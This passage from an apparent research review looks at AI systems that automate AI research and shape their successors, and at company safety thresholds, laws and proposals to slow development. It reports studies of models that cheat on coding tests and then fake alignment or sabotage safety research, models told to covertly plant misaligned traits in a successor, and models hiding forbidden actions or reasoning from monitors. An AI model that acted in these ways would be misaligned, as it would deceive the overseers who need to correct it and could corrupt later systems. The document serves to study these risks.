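The results may differ mainly because of where each round of training starts. Small changes can build up when each round continues from the previous round's weights, but a model trained from a fresh start inherits only what the training data carries. If that is right, flaws are more likely to grow during repeated post-training of one model than between separately pretrained generations. But the experiments also used different training methods, so this explanation needs a direct test.

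### From cheating to sabotage

A model might also interfere with its successor because of something it learned in training. In November 2025, Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, in which Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues studied models that learned to cheat on coding tasks, for example by making tests pass without solving the problem. According to Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, the models went on to misbehave in ways nobody had trained them to, including pretending to be aligned and sabotaging safety research.

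Attempts to repeat this outside Anthropic have had mixed results. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) reports experiments at AISI on openly available models. Most learned to cheat, but wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. In the runs with the clearest effects, the overall rate of misbehaviour was between about 2% and 15%. Much of it came from one test, in which a model can frame a human colleague to expand its own role. The worst model did this 71% of the time. Jose and Stastny found a more consistent effect in a version of Meta's Llama, where misalignment rose as the model learned to cheat.

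The mitigation that worked best at Anthropic was "inoculation prompting", telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable on these tasks. The model still cheats, but the cheating no longer counts as disobedience and is less likely to lead to other bad behaviour. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, inoculated models scored about the same on misalignment as models that had never learned to cheat. Golechha and colleagues, however, saw no measurable benefit from inoculation.

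After a mitigation, a model can pass standard tests and still misbehave on other prompts. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% harmless conversation. The model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard test questions, but to 25% when the prompt asked for the answer as code. Inoculation prompting left similar hidden misbehaviour, though less of it when the model trained on its own outputs. An automated researcher would do much of its work in code, so tests in ordinary conversation could miss this kind of flaw.

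In *RSI Control*, Zhou and Sehwag (2026) told six frontier models to covertly give a successor a misaligned property, and all six completed a substantial share of these tasks. This is evidence of ability, since the models were following instructions. The cheating experiments are better evidence of inclination, but they relied on staged scenarios. None of these studies found a model shaping a real successor on its own initiative.

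### Honest mistakes and divided responsibility

Jose and Stastny also produced a good example of a mistake that later work could have built on. To protect a model before it learned to cheat, they trained it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented cheating as a useful way to find faults in training tasks. The fix seemed to work, as the model spoke well of cheating and defended that view when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than models without the fix, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 on a combined scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.36.

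An automated researcher that stopped after the first tests could have recommended the fix in good faith, and every later model might then have trained on those documents. Jose and Stastny discovered the problem only because they continued to the next stage of training. At a frontier company that stage may be expensive, and there will be pressure to skip it.

Mistakes may also be more likely when many agents share the work. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. Meeting both targets was impossible, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating 27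 of them, the minimum needed to reach 95%, would cost an average of $1,445 across all 100.

Single agents usually gave more weight to catching sepsis than teams did. With Claude Mythos Preview, teams caught a share of cases 59 percentage points lower, equivalent to missing 16 or 17 more of the 28 patients. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and one point for Sonnet 4.6. But stronger models didn't always have larger gaps. When the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. Testing one agent therefore predicts a team's behavior poorly.

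Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which members of a group leave a problem to somebody else. Agents in teams were less likely to run the complete program on real data, so they noticed fewer dangerous results. When they noticed one, they were less likely to fix it, often because the fault lay outside their own part. Single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average, but only about 4 points higher after adjusting for whether anyone had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it. This explanation fit the news task less well.

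Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems. Telling every programmer to take responsibility for the whole system didn't either. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent the safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work. Similar measures helped teams of Claude Opus 4.1 that wrote consulting proposals, some for clients with unethical aims.

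None of these tasks was AI research, and every team used Claude. The experiments also forced a choice between safety and cost that real projects can sometimes avoid. But the same thing could happen when agents build a successor. One might filter the data, another write the training code and a third run the evaluations, each doing its part well, while none checks whether the finished model is safe.

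### The experiment nobody has run

No public experiment has run a full chain in which models choose the data, write the training code, and train and test their successors over several generations. Each existing study tests one part of this process. In most of the chains above, people designed every step and the models only supplied text.

A full experiment could start with two sets of chains that are identical except that the first model in one set has a known but harmless flaw. At each generation, researchers would measure how much more common the flaw was in that set. Dividing this difference by the previous generation's difference gives an inheritance ratio. The flaw is fading if the ratio is below 1 and growing if it is above 1. For the owls, the ratio was 0.56 at the first step and averaged about 0.9 after that. Researchers would need many chains, because when Vo and colleagues trained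 teachers that differed only in their random seed, the share of each teacher's output that passed the filter ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%.

To find out which route mattered, researchers could swap parts between the two sets. If a successor built with the flawed model's data and the sound model's code still had the flaw, it must have come through the data. Researchers would also have to look for changes they had not planted. *SAHOO* (2026) proposes a "Goal Drift Index" for this, which tracks changes in the meaning, wording, structure and statistical pattern of a model's outputs. But a model can change its style without changing its aims, so researchers would need to combine the index with direct tests of behaviour and probes of internal activity.

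A full chain of models might turn out better than experiments on its separate steps suggest. Anthropic considers it possible that rare misalignment will compound as models build their successors, but also that sufficiently aligned models will find solutions people have not reached, or stop development if they can't. No model in the owl chains was asked to check what it passed on. When Claude Sonnet 5 was given the task of improving a stronger model, it greatly reduced that model's measured faults. Useful traits can also pass through the hidden channel. In one *Beyond Owls* experiment, a student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27% to 60% after it trained on unrelated answers from a teacher that was good at counting them.

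Careful models would probably correct an inherited flaw only if they recognised it as a flaw. A model that has picked up some false facts can check them against other sources. A model that has come to approve of cheating, as Jose and Stastny's did, may see nothing to correct, and may write tests that its successor can pass by cheating. The experiment should therefore plant both kinds of flaw. If the chains removed the false facts but kept the approval of cheating, the catch rate, which mattered so much in the ten-generation example, would be lowest for flaws that affect a model's own judgement.

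## Research priorities drawn from the argument

People can't rely on an automated researcher that approves of cheating to remove that trait from its successor, so they have good reason to get its judgement right before it takes over the research. Several alignment researchers reached that conclusion years before these experiments and wrote plans based on it. The plans are good evidence of what these researchers thought worth doing, but not of whether companies moved staff, money or compute as a result.

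### A minimal viable product for alignment

In business, a minimal viable product is the simplest version of a product that is useful enough to release and improve. Jan Leike, who then led OpenAI's alignment work, applied the idea to alignment in 2022. He argued that it would be enough to build a system that helps people find better alignment techniques for more capable systems, a less ambitious goal than solving the alignment problem once and for all.

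An AI system able to automate AI research has to be good at alignment research and aligned enough for people to use its results. The method used to align it doesn't have to work on a superintelligence, because the system's work includes finding one that does. In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, Jan Leike said he didn't know how to align a system vastly smarter than people, and that perhaps nobody alive today could work it out. He thought aligning the next generation of models was a substantially easier problem, and the one people needed to solve.

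Leike was optimistic mainly because he thought that evaluating work is easier than producing it, in alignment research as in many other tasks. A mathematician can often follow a proof they could never have found. If alignment research is similar, people can use a system that has better ideas than they do and keep the ideas that hold up. This is most plausible for what Carlsmith calls "number-go-up" research and least plausible for conceptual work, which includes judging whether a new system is safe. A minimal product might therefore do a great deal of useful research and still leave people unable to make that judgement, which is the most important decision.

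The proposal also changed the value of other research. One commenter said that weak AI systems that help with alignment were a significant reason for their optimism, and a major reason their own work might not matter in the long term. The same commenter saw many ways that delegating alignment work to AI could fail.

### Superalignment

OpenAI turned the idea into a programme in July 2023, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. According to AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), the team planned to solve alignment for superintelligent AI in four years. It intended to work out how to build a trustworthy AI alignment researcher of about human level, then use it to solve the rest of the problem.

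The team wanted a training method that would work on tasks people can't judge well. It also planned to test its methods by deliberately training misaligned models and checking whether the methods could detect them. Some of its research continued after the team ended. The weak-to-strong problem that Anthropic's agents worked on in 2026 came from this team, and in 2024 Leike and colleagues published work on models that help people find bugs in AI-written code.

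OpenAI promised the team 20% of the compute it had secured by July 2023, for use over four years. That was a fixed amount, not a share of what the company might own later. If OpenAI's compute kept growing 3.7-fold a year, the rate Ho and Whitfill estimated, that amount would be about 1.5% of the total two years later.

The team didn't last long enough to test this. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it, ending the largest public commitment of compute to this research. Leike wrote that safety had come second to products and that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune, citing people familiar with the team, reported that it never received anything close to the promised share. Leike continued the research at Anthropic, where his group studies how to align an automated alignment researcher.

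### Plans for a short deadline

*The Checklist* (2024) is by Sam Bowman, who led a technical safety research group at Anthropic. He calls it his own opinionated view of what Anthropic, or a similar company, would have to achieve. Its three chapters cover preparation, a period of "Making the AI Systems Do Our Homework", and the period after that.

In the middle period, AI has an enormous effect on the world but mostly succeeds in human-like ways that people can at least loosely follow. It greatly speeds up capabilities and safety research without setting off an intelligence explosion. Bowman's plan requires early systems that are aligned well enough to use, and it relies on them to do much of the work of making far more capable systems safe. The plan also requires the middle period to last long enough for them to do that work. Bowman expected the period to arrive gradually, which would help,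 but companies can't choose how long it lasts unless they can slow down.

The first task in Bowman's preparation chapter is to avoid falling behind on capabilities. This follows from the argument about pivotal systems, because if the most important safety work is on the most capable models, safety researchers need a company that has those models. But a company can give that reason for continuing at every stage, including when it ought to stop.

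According to the plan on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog that allows for second tries, if the first automated researchers were inclined to sabotage research or hold back their best work, people would at best lose a great deal because they couldn't trust their best tools. At worst, they would trust those tools and fail to notice or undo the damage. The plan also states that knowing whether alignment has worked would be very valuable, but that researchers are unlikely to find out well enough in time.

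Marius Hobbhahn heads Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming. He asked what companies would do if they really believed AI could replace a top researcher by 2027. In *What's the short timeline plan* (2025), he set two minimum requirements. Companies must keep their model weights and algorithmic secrets secure, and the first AI capable of alignment research must not be scheming.

The second requirement is weaker than Superalignment's goal of a "trustworthy" researcher. A system that doesn't scheme can still produce the convincing but wrong research that worries Wentworth, so meeting this requirement would make delegation possible without making the results reliable. The first requirement protects whatever time the company has, because a rival that steals the weights can use the automated researchers without any of the precautions.

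A commenter pointed out that Hobbhahn's plan assumes governments won't intervene and technical tools will provide most of the safety. Someone who shared his timelines but doubted those tools might instead work on getting the US government to oversee AI development, restrain the race and improve security. People who accept the argument about pivotal systems can therefore agree on when safety work is most valuable and still disagree about which kind to do.

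### When to hand over

Joshua Clymer's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* (2025) sets out a plan for a careful AI company, an imagined developer called Magma that is within a few months of the frontier. Clymer assumes that AI can automate Magma's research within three years, and that vastly superhuman AI might follow within another year. Magma doesn't know how hard it will be to make powerful AI safe. Clymer thinks this makes it less attractive to try to shut everything down immediately, since doing so is most promising if safety is very difficult.

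Clymer thinks Magma should spend most of its safety resources on preparation until AI is speeding up research considerably, including preparation for getting safety research from AI systems. In a companion essay about passing responsibility to AI, he writes that his goal as a safety researcher is to put himself out of a job. He thinks researchers should aim to replace themselves safely with AI agents and leave the alignment of superintelligence to them.

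| Plan | What must be true of the first automated researchers | What people leave to them |
|---|---|---|
| Leike's minimal product | Useful at alignment research, with results people can judge | Better techniques for the next systems |
| Superalignment | Trustworthy and about as capable as human researchers | The rest of the alignment problem |
| *The Checklist* | Well enough aligned to use, and mostly understandable | Much of the work on far more capable systems |
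| Hobbhahn's plan | Not scheming, and secure against theft | Alignment research beyond the minimum |
| Clymer's plans | Safe enough to replace human safety researchers | The alignment of superintelligence |

People need to know more about AI systems before they leave more to them. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that people who stop checking everything give AI systems the power to take over. Conditions for handoff are meant to define when people can safely stop checking.

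A commenter on *The Checklist* proposed an unusually demanding set of conditions for a handoff to AI systems. People should trust the systems' judgement and alignment at least as much as those of well-regarded humans. The commenter expects ruling out serious misalignment to be the hardest part in practice, but the systems must also be competent at philosophy and really try to answer questions that people find almost impossible to check. After the handoff, there should be more than three years before competition forces anyone to build substantially superhuman AI.

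The last condition depends heavily on other companies. At 30 times human speed, AI systems could do the equivalent of 90 consecutive years of work in three years. A company with a two-month lead that refused to fall behind would get only five years of work. Greenblatt roughly guessed that the systems would need 20. By these estimates, a company could meet every condition concerning its own models and still lack the time to use them safely, unless its rivals slowed down too. The commenter would use huge amounts of AI labour to gain time, starting before the systems were ready for a full handoff.

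*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends conditions for a different setting, a US government project that takes over AGI development. A board of technical experts would set limits on what automated researchers may do, and could veto new training runs or wider permissions. Required oversight would increase as AI sped up the research. The project would therefore hand over particular powers through a series of decisions instead of all at once on a single date. It would also need a research agenda for using automated systems to improve safety as well as capabilities.

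Most of these conditions are easier to state than to test. People can check whether a system stays within its permissions, but not easily whether it is trying its hardest on a question whose answer nobody knows. Carlsmith's tests on questions with known answers would help only if the system wasn't scheming. A company that decides its conditions in advance at least makes it harder for its staff to lower the standard once they have a system they want to use.

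### What people can do beforehand

The plans imply several kinds of work for the years before a handoff. The first is to make models honest and reliable as researchers, which a polite and harmless chatbot may not be. Such models report failed experiments, admit when they don't know something, and put as much effort into safety research as into work that raises the company's revenue.

People also have to learn to judge what the models produce. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) assumes that people will need AI help to oversee sufficiently powerful systems. Researchers can develop that help on today's models, while people can still tell when it is wrong. If they wait until they need it, they may have no independent way to check it.

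Preparing tasks for AI systems may be as important as more glamorous research. "Solve alignment" is a poor research task. Safety researchers can prepare better ones now, as people did before Anthropic's August experiment, by breaking broad questions into smaller ones, writing down what would count as an answer, and collecting known mistakes to test reviewers on. A company that suddenly automates its research would then have useful safety tasks ready for its AI systems from the first day.

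Measuring acceleration tells people how much time they have for the other research priorities. Hastings-Woodhouse would require technical teams to report at regular intervals, whenever effective compute has grown by a set amount, and whenever a model shows a listed ability. Reports triggered by compute growth would come twice as often if progress doubled in speed, without anyone having to notice the change and alter the schedule.

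She would also have the project track how hard alignment is proving. Methods that reduce cheating, deception and vulnerability to jailbreaks, and keep working as models get larger, would be some evidence that alignment is easier. Persistent difficulty would be a reason to stop before building anything smarter than people. So current research is useful even when it fails, provided someone with the power to stop the project learns of the failure.

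Most of the plans also call for companies to monitor internal models that might be misaligned.

### Work that lost priority

If AI systems will soon be able to do alignment research, people have less reason to start work that takes a decade. They also have less reason to study problems that will arise only in far stronger systems, since the automated researchers would reach those problems first. In its plan, Google DeepMind considers powerful AI by 2030 plausible and therefore aims for an "anytime" approach, meaning it could put its safety measures in place quickly if necessary. Hobbhahn puts continued work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, in the second layer of his plan, below the essential measures.

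The case for dropping long projects depends on dates that nobody knows. Suppose a ten-year project, if finished in time, is worth three times as much as an 18-month project that is sure to finish. The longer project is the better choice if it has more than a one in three chance of finishing before AI makes it redundant. The required chance is lower if a half-finished project is useful, for instance because automated researchers could continue it. Long-term theoretical work may also give people the knowledge they need to judge an AI system's theories, and they can't acquire that knowledge at short notice.

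Two leading interpretability teams have recently changed direction. Anthropic's had long aimed to understand neural networks fully, by breaking them into parts and describing how those parts produce behaviour. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the previous year towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

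Lindsey argues that Anthropic increasingly needs interpretability to understand misaligned behaviour, catch it during training and use, and predict how training will affect later alignment. Another reason is that models can now do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems that way, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. Finally, models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, so people want investigations that can establish why.

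The old aim had also proved difficult. Lindsey reports more success with translating a model's internal activity into text, although the tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary defence. The team still does basic research on model cognition and how training generalises.

Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had already made a similar change by December 2025. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Smith and colleagues describe moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that directly affect whether AGI goes well, and using experiments to measure progress. Nanda said in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that one influence was Anthropic's research into whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised safety tests as tests.

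Both shifts fit the argument about pivotal systems, but they don't show that the argument caused them. A team that expected automated research to be decades away might make the same change if its main project were going slowly and current models were breaking into computers. Lindsey's point about unwritten reasoning has the closest link to the argument, since people who hand research to AI systems will depend heavily on knowing what those systems are thinking. Still, a change in a team's daily work is better evidence than one researcher's plan, because it uses staff time that could have gone to something else.

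By that standard, the record is mixed. Anthropic has a team working on automated alignment research and has run two experiments on it. OpenAI created a team and promised it compute, but then dissolved the team. Bowman, Hobbhahn and Clymer wrote plans that didn't commit anyone's budget, and Clymer's plan is about a fictional company.

### Who gets the AI labour

All of these plans need a company to assign its automated researchers to alignment, and critics doubt that it would. Companies already employ many human researchers and assign most of them to capabilities. The first company to build human-level AI will probably have a rival a few months behind, so it can give the same reason it gives today for not putting safety first. A company might reply that present systems aren't dangerous enough to justify a change, but that human-level systems nearly will be. This would be easier to believe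 if companies were already moving resources toward alignment, and what happened to OpenAI's 20% commitment is not encouraging.

Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, and 50 of them (5%) work on safety. It then builds AI systems that can do the work of 40,000 researchers, the figure in Davidson's example, and splits their labour in the same proportion. Safety gets the equivalent of 2,000 researchers and capabilities gets 38,000. Each side has 40 times as much labour as before, and capabilities still has 19 times as much as safety.

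Defenders of the plans reply that 5% of a much larger workforce may be enough. If alignment and capabilities research speed up equally, safety researchers can do as much work on each generation of AI as they do now, even though each generation lasts for less time. The workforce doing alignment research would also become more capable as the problem got harder. And extra labour may help alignment research more than capabilities research, because many alignment experiments need less compute.

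Suppose, in a Cobb-Douglas model, that compute has a weight of 0.5 in capabilities research and 0.2 in alignment research, and that neither gets more compute. With 40 times the labour, capabilities research would go 40^0.5, or about 6.3, times as fast, and alignment research would go 40^0.8, or about 19, times as fast. But if people still had to do half of the alignment research at their old speed, alignment research as a whole would go at most twice as fast.

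| Share of AI labour for safety | Speed of capabilities research | Speed of alignment research, fully automated | Speed of alignment research, half left to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.3 times | 19 times | 1.95 times |
| 50% | 4.6 times | 121 times | 2.0 times |

If AI can do all of the alignment research, raising alignment's share of the AI labour from 5% to 50% makes that research more than six times as fast and slows capabilities research by only about a quarter, so a company short of compute would give up less than it might expect. But if people remain the bottleneck, the extra labour achieves almost nothing, and the company would do better to slow down or find faster ways for people to judge the work.

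The weights are invented, and the table doesn't show how much alignment research is enough. Critics who think alignment is far harder than capabilities say a threefold speed advantage wouldn't make up for both the difficulty and the small share, and that the advantage would have to be several orders of magnitude. Greenblatt was much more hopeful in a rough estimate that also assumed a 5% share, but only for a company whose first automated researchers were already aligned.

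Companies could at least show how they divide their AI agents' labour between safety and other research. OpenAI already counts the hours that agents work for its research organisation, so it could publish the share spent on safety, along with safety's share of the compute for experiments. It would need a strict definition of safety research that excluded work with a commercial payoff, such as stopping a coding model from cheating on its tests. Otherwise, the published share could rise well above 5% without any more research on whether the next automated researcher is safe to rely on.

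## Company thresholds, reporting rules and proposals to slow down

A company decides for itself how much safety work to assign its automated researchers, and largely decides what to do once it has them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a framework with capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the company says it will add safeguards, report or stop. All three now include thresholds for AI research.

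Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains much of the argument about pivotal systems. It warns that AI systems used heavily inside AI companies could manipulate the training of their successors and the evidence about their safety. It adds that by the time AI automates research, anyone assessing the risks should allow for the possibility that AI systems have tampered with much of the key evidence.

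The first version of Anthropic's policy, in 2023, had no threshold for AI research. The company added one in October 2024 and split it the following March into one level for automating entry-level research and another for dramatically accelerating progress. It rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, then revised the threshold's definition in April and again in July. The company says the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement and "has proven difficult to operationalize".

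### What triggers each threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, and in May 2026 OpenAI (2026) said it was still the foundation of the company's approach. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from April 2026.

| Threshold | Trigger | What the company must do | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, automated R&D | AI could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI progress doubles, plausibly because of AI | Carry out planned security, logging and alignment measures; delay only in certain competitive situations | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
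| OpenAI, High | AI helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would, compared with 2024 | Put safeguards in place before release | Company leaders, advised by a Safety Advisory Group |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman AI research scientist, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Put safeguards in place during development, and halt until it has specified them | The same |
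| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI has made progress substantially faster than historical rates | Approve a safety case before release or high-risk internal use | An internal "governance function" |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | The same, with stronger recommended security | The same |

The same speed-up could cross one company's threshold but not another's. If AI doubled the pace of progress at all three companies, Anthropic would probably have crossed its threshold, while OpenAI would be far short of the fivefold speed-up in its Critical level. Google DeepMind gives no number, so it would have to decide whether doubling counts as "substantially" faster.

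OpenAI's Critical level calls for the strongest response, a halt, but it also comes latest. By the time a company has progressed five times as fast for several months, it has already gone through several generations of models. Google DeepMind's rule is better suited to internal deployment. It counts automating AI research as a high-risk internal use, so the company must approve a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, before using a model for it. But this requirement doesn't apply to further development of the model.

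Each company assesses itself against its own thresholds. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that outside evaluators tested GPT-5.5 for biological, cyber and sandbagging risks, but not for self-improvement. It also criticises OpenAI for never defining the safeguards that would satisfy its Critical standard. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes the new version of the framework as an improvement but finds that it still relies on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

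Anthropic goes further on outside review. If a risk report covers a model over the threshold and leaves out information that readers need to judge the risk, at least one outside reviewer must see an almost unredacted version and publish an assessment. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern Anthropic, must approve them. Reviews can have some effect even without veto power. After reviewing the company's February report, METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

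### Anthropic crosses its own line

Anthropic's policy defines a doubled pace as making two years of progress, at the earlier rate, in one year. If training compute and algorithmic efficiency had each been tripling every year, effective compute would have been growing ninefold a year, and a doubled pace would mean 81-fold growth in a year. This is a much higher bar than making researchers twice as productive.

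The pace must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

In August 2026 Anthropic said it had not reached the threshold at which AI significantly accelerates research and development. On November 2, in a filing for its share offering, it said it "may imminently meet" that threshold. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*, reported that Anthropic had not found that any current model met the threshold and was still assessing the data. The company also said it had no plans to let Claude design and build its successors without substantial human oversight, even if that became technically possible, and was considering a policy change to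 keep people in control.

Three days later, METR published its review of the August report. METR found that the models Anthropic had on July 15 might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. On November 6, Cotra wrote that, by her reading of METR's findings and the policy, Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

Anthropic then changed its position. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a second amendment to the filing, dated November 10, in which the company said it had determined that it met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had said it didn't think this model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be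 true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading.

### How the baseline changes the answer

Much of the disagreement comes from which past rate of progress is used for comparison. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress after October 2025 was about twice as fast as in the previous year and a half. Cotra's summary of the policy mentions only the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and by that standard a doubling is enough.

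But the policy also mentions the rate Anthropic would "expect". If this means the rate it would expect with its present staff and compute but no help from AI, METR's figures imply that this rate was about 1.2 times the old pace. Doubling it would require 2.4 times the old pace, which is more than METR's central estimate of 2.

The historical baseline is uncertain too. Claude was already writing some of Anthropic's code in 2025. If the company decided that AI's help had become significant by mid-2025, it would have to exclude the later months from the baseline. That would remove any boost AI gave in those months and make the later speed-up look larger. Even if everyone agrees on the dates, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the overall speed-up is wide enough to support either answer.

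Anthropic's July revision dealt with another ambiguity. If AI only kept progress at its old rate when it would otherwise have slowed, the company would not count the threshold as crossed, even if the pace was double what it would have been without AI. Its reason is that such a trend might continue without accelerating. Yet Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) describes the August risk report as comparing the speed of research with what it would have been without AI. By METR's later figures, that comparison gives a factor of about 1.7, and the comparison with past progress gives 2.

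The words "observe or expect" let the company act before it has conclusive data, which is useful when progress is fast, but they also make it harder for outsiders to judge when it should have acted. Anthropic could have specified in advance which months formed the baseline, which index it would use, and how likely a doubling had to be. METR and Anthropic's own researchers would then have been answering the same question, though they would still have disagreed about some of the evidence.

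Crossing the threshold has had limited formal consequences so far. Outside review is required when a risk report covers a model over the threshold, and Anthropic has not said that any current model is over it. The policy's rules on delay depend on competitors. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic must delay until it matches their precautions. Neither rule applies if even one close competitor is careless, which is probably the most likely situation because the leading companies are no more than about two months apart.

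In February, Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped a pledge to stop training if a model reached a certain threshold and the company couldn't be certain it would be safe. An executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Under the current policy, Anthropic can still pause in other circumstances and says it would strongly consider doing so.

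### What the law requires for internal models

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, applies directly to some internal use of AI models. Large frontier developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model will get around oversight. They must also send summaries of their assessments of these risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

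Companies must report certain incidents within 15 days. These include cases where, outside a test designed to provoke it, a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. That could cover an automated researcher that secretly tampered with its successor, but the company would have to notice the tampering to report it.

The law leaves large gaps. The developer writes its own assessments, no outside auditor has to check them, and the summaries don't have to be public. The law counts a risk as catastrophic only if it could lead to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over a billion dollars in damage, so faster AI research doesn't count by itself. A company also doesn't need permission to start using a model internally.

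The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate and secure them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice explains how companies can comply and calls for risk assessments throughout a model's life, including before release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote partly to show how it follows the code, includes a risk tier for loss of control and procedures for reporting incidents to outsiders.

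However, the Act's main duties apply to models that a company places on the European market, so a company that plans to sell a model there has reason to assess it early. Its duties to European regulators are much less clear for a model that it keeps for its own research, like the one Anthropic had in 2026 and didn't intend to release. If such a model helped build a product that Europeans later used, regulators would examine the product but might not have seen the model.

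Neither law contains anything like Anthropic's acceleration threshold. To cover the danger that the pivotal-systems argument describes, lawmakers could require companies to report a large change in the pace of progress, or the use of a model for largely autonomous research. Anthropic's voluntary policy already requires the company's risk reports to cover any internal models it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

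### Proposals to pace AI development

On July 28, 2026, employees of several AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signatories included senior executives. A few days later, Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signatories, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence. The reference list of *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) gives the number as 1,386.

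The statement, as reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, warns that automated research could make capabilities advance faster than people can understand or control. It says every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier". It does not yet ask anyone to slow down. The statement is good evidence that many insiders want the option of slowing down, but not that they agree on when to use it, because people with very different views of the danger could sign the statement.

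The Hugging Face breach made the subject more urgent. In Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause its own model training. He told a podcast that companies might have to pace development to give society time to adapt. OpenAI therefore paused without an agreement, though a short pause after an accident is a much smaller sacrifice than an open-ended one.

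*A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), issued in September by the lawmakers behind three state laws, called on the companies to coordinate on pacing. Brinsa notes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down the same month. Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic itself would slow or pause only if rivals at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

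An agreement to slow down, rather than stop, would need a shared measure of capability. One candidate is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text and is *e* raised to the power of the model's average loss. A model with a perplexity of 7 is on average as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among seven equally likely ones. Cutting the loss from 2.0 to 1.9 lowers perplexity from about 7.4 to 6.7. Perplexity takes little compute to calculate and doesn't saturate the way benchmarks do, but two companies' figures are comparable only if both test on the same text and adjust for differences in how their models divide it into tokens.

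In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan describes loss as a useful way to forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But a company that reached a limit based on loss could get around it by spending its compute on post-training instead, which can make a model far better at research without improving its prediction of ordinary text. An agreement based on loss would then slow progress toward automated researchers through pretraining but encourage it through post-training.

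### Why each company's choice depends on the other's

Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist who works on game theory, models the decision in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* Each of two players, which could be companies or countries, chooses whether to start recursive self-improvement. Starting is worth 1 to the player that does it and nothing to the other, but it causes expected damage *r* to both.

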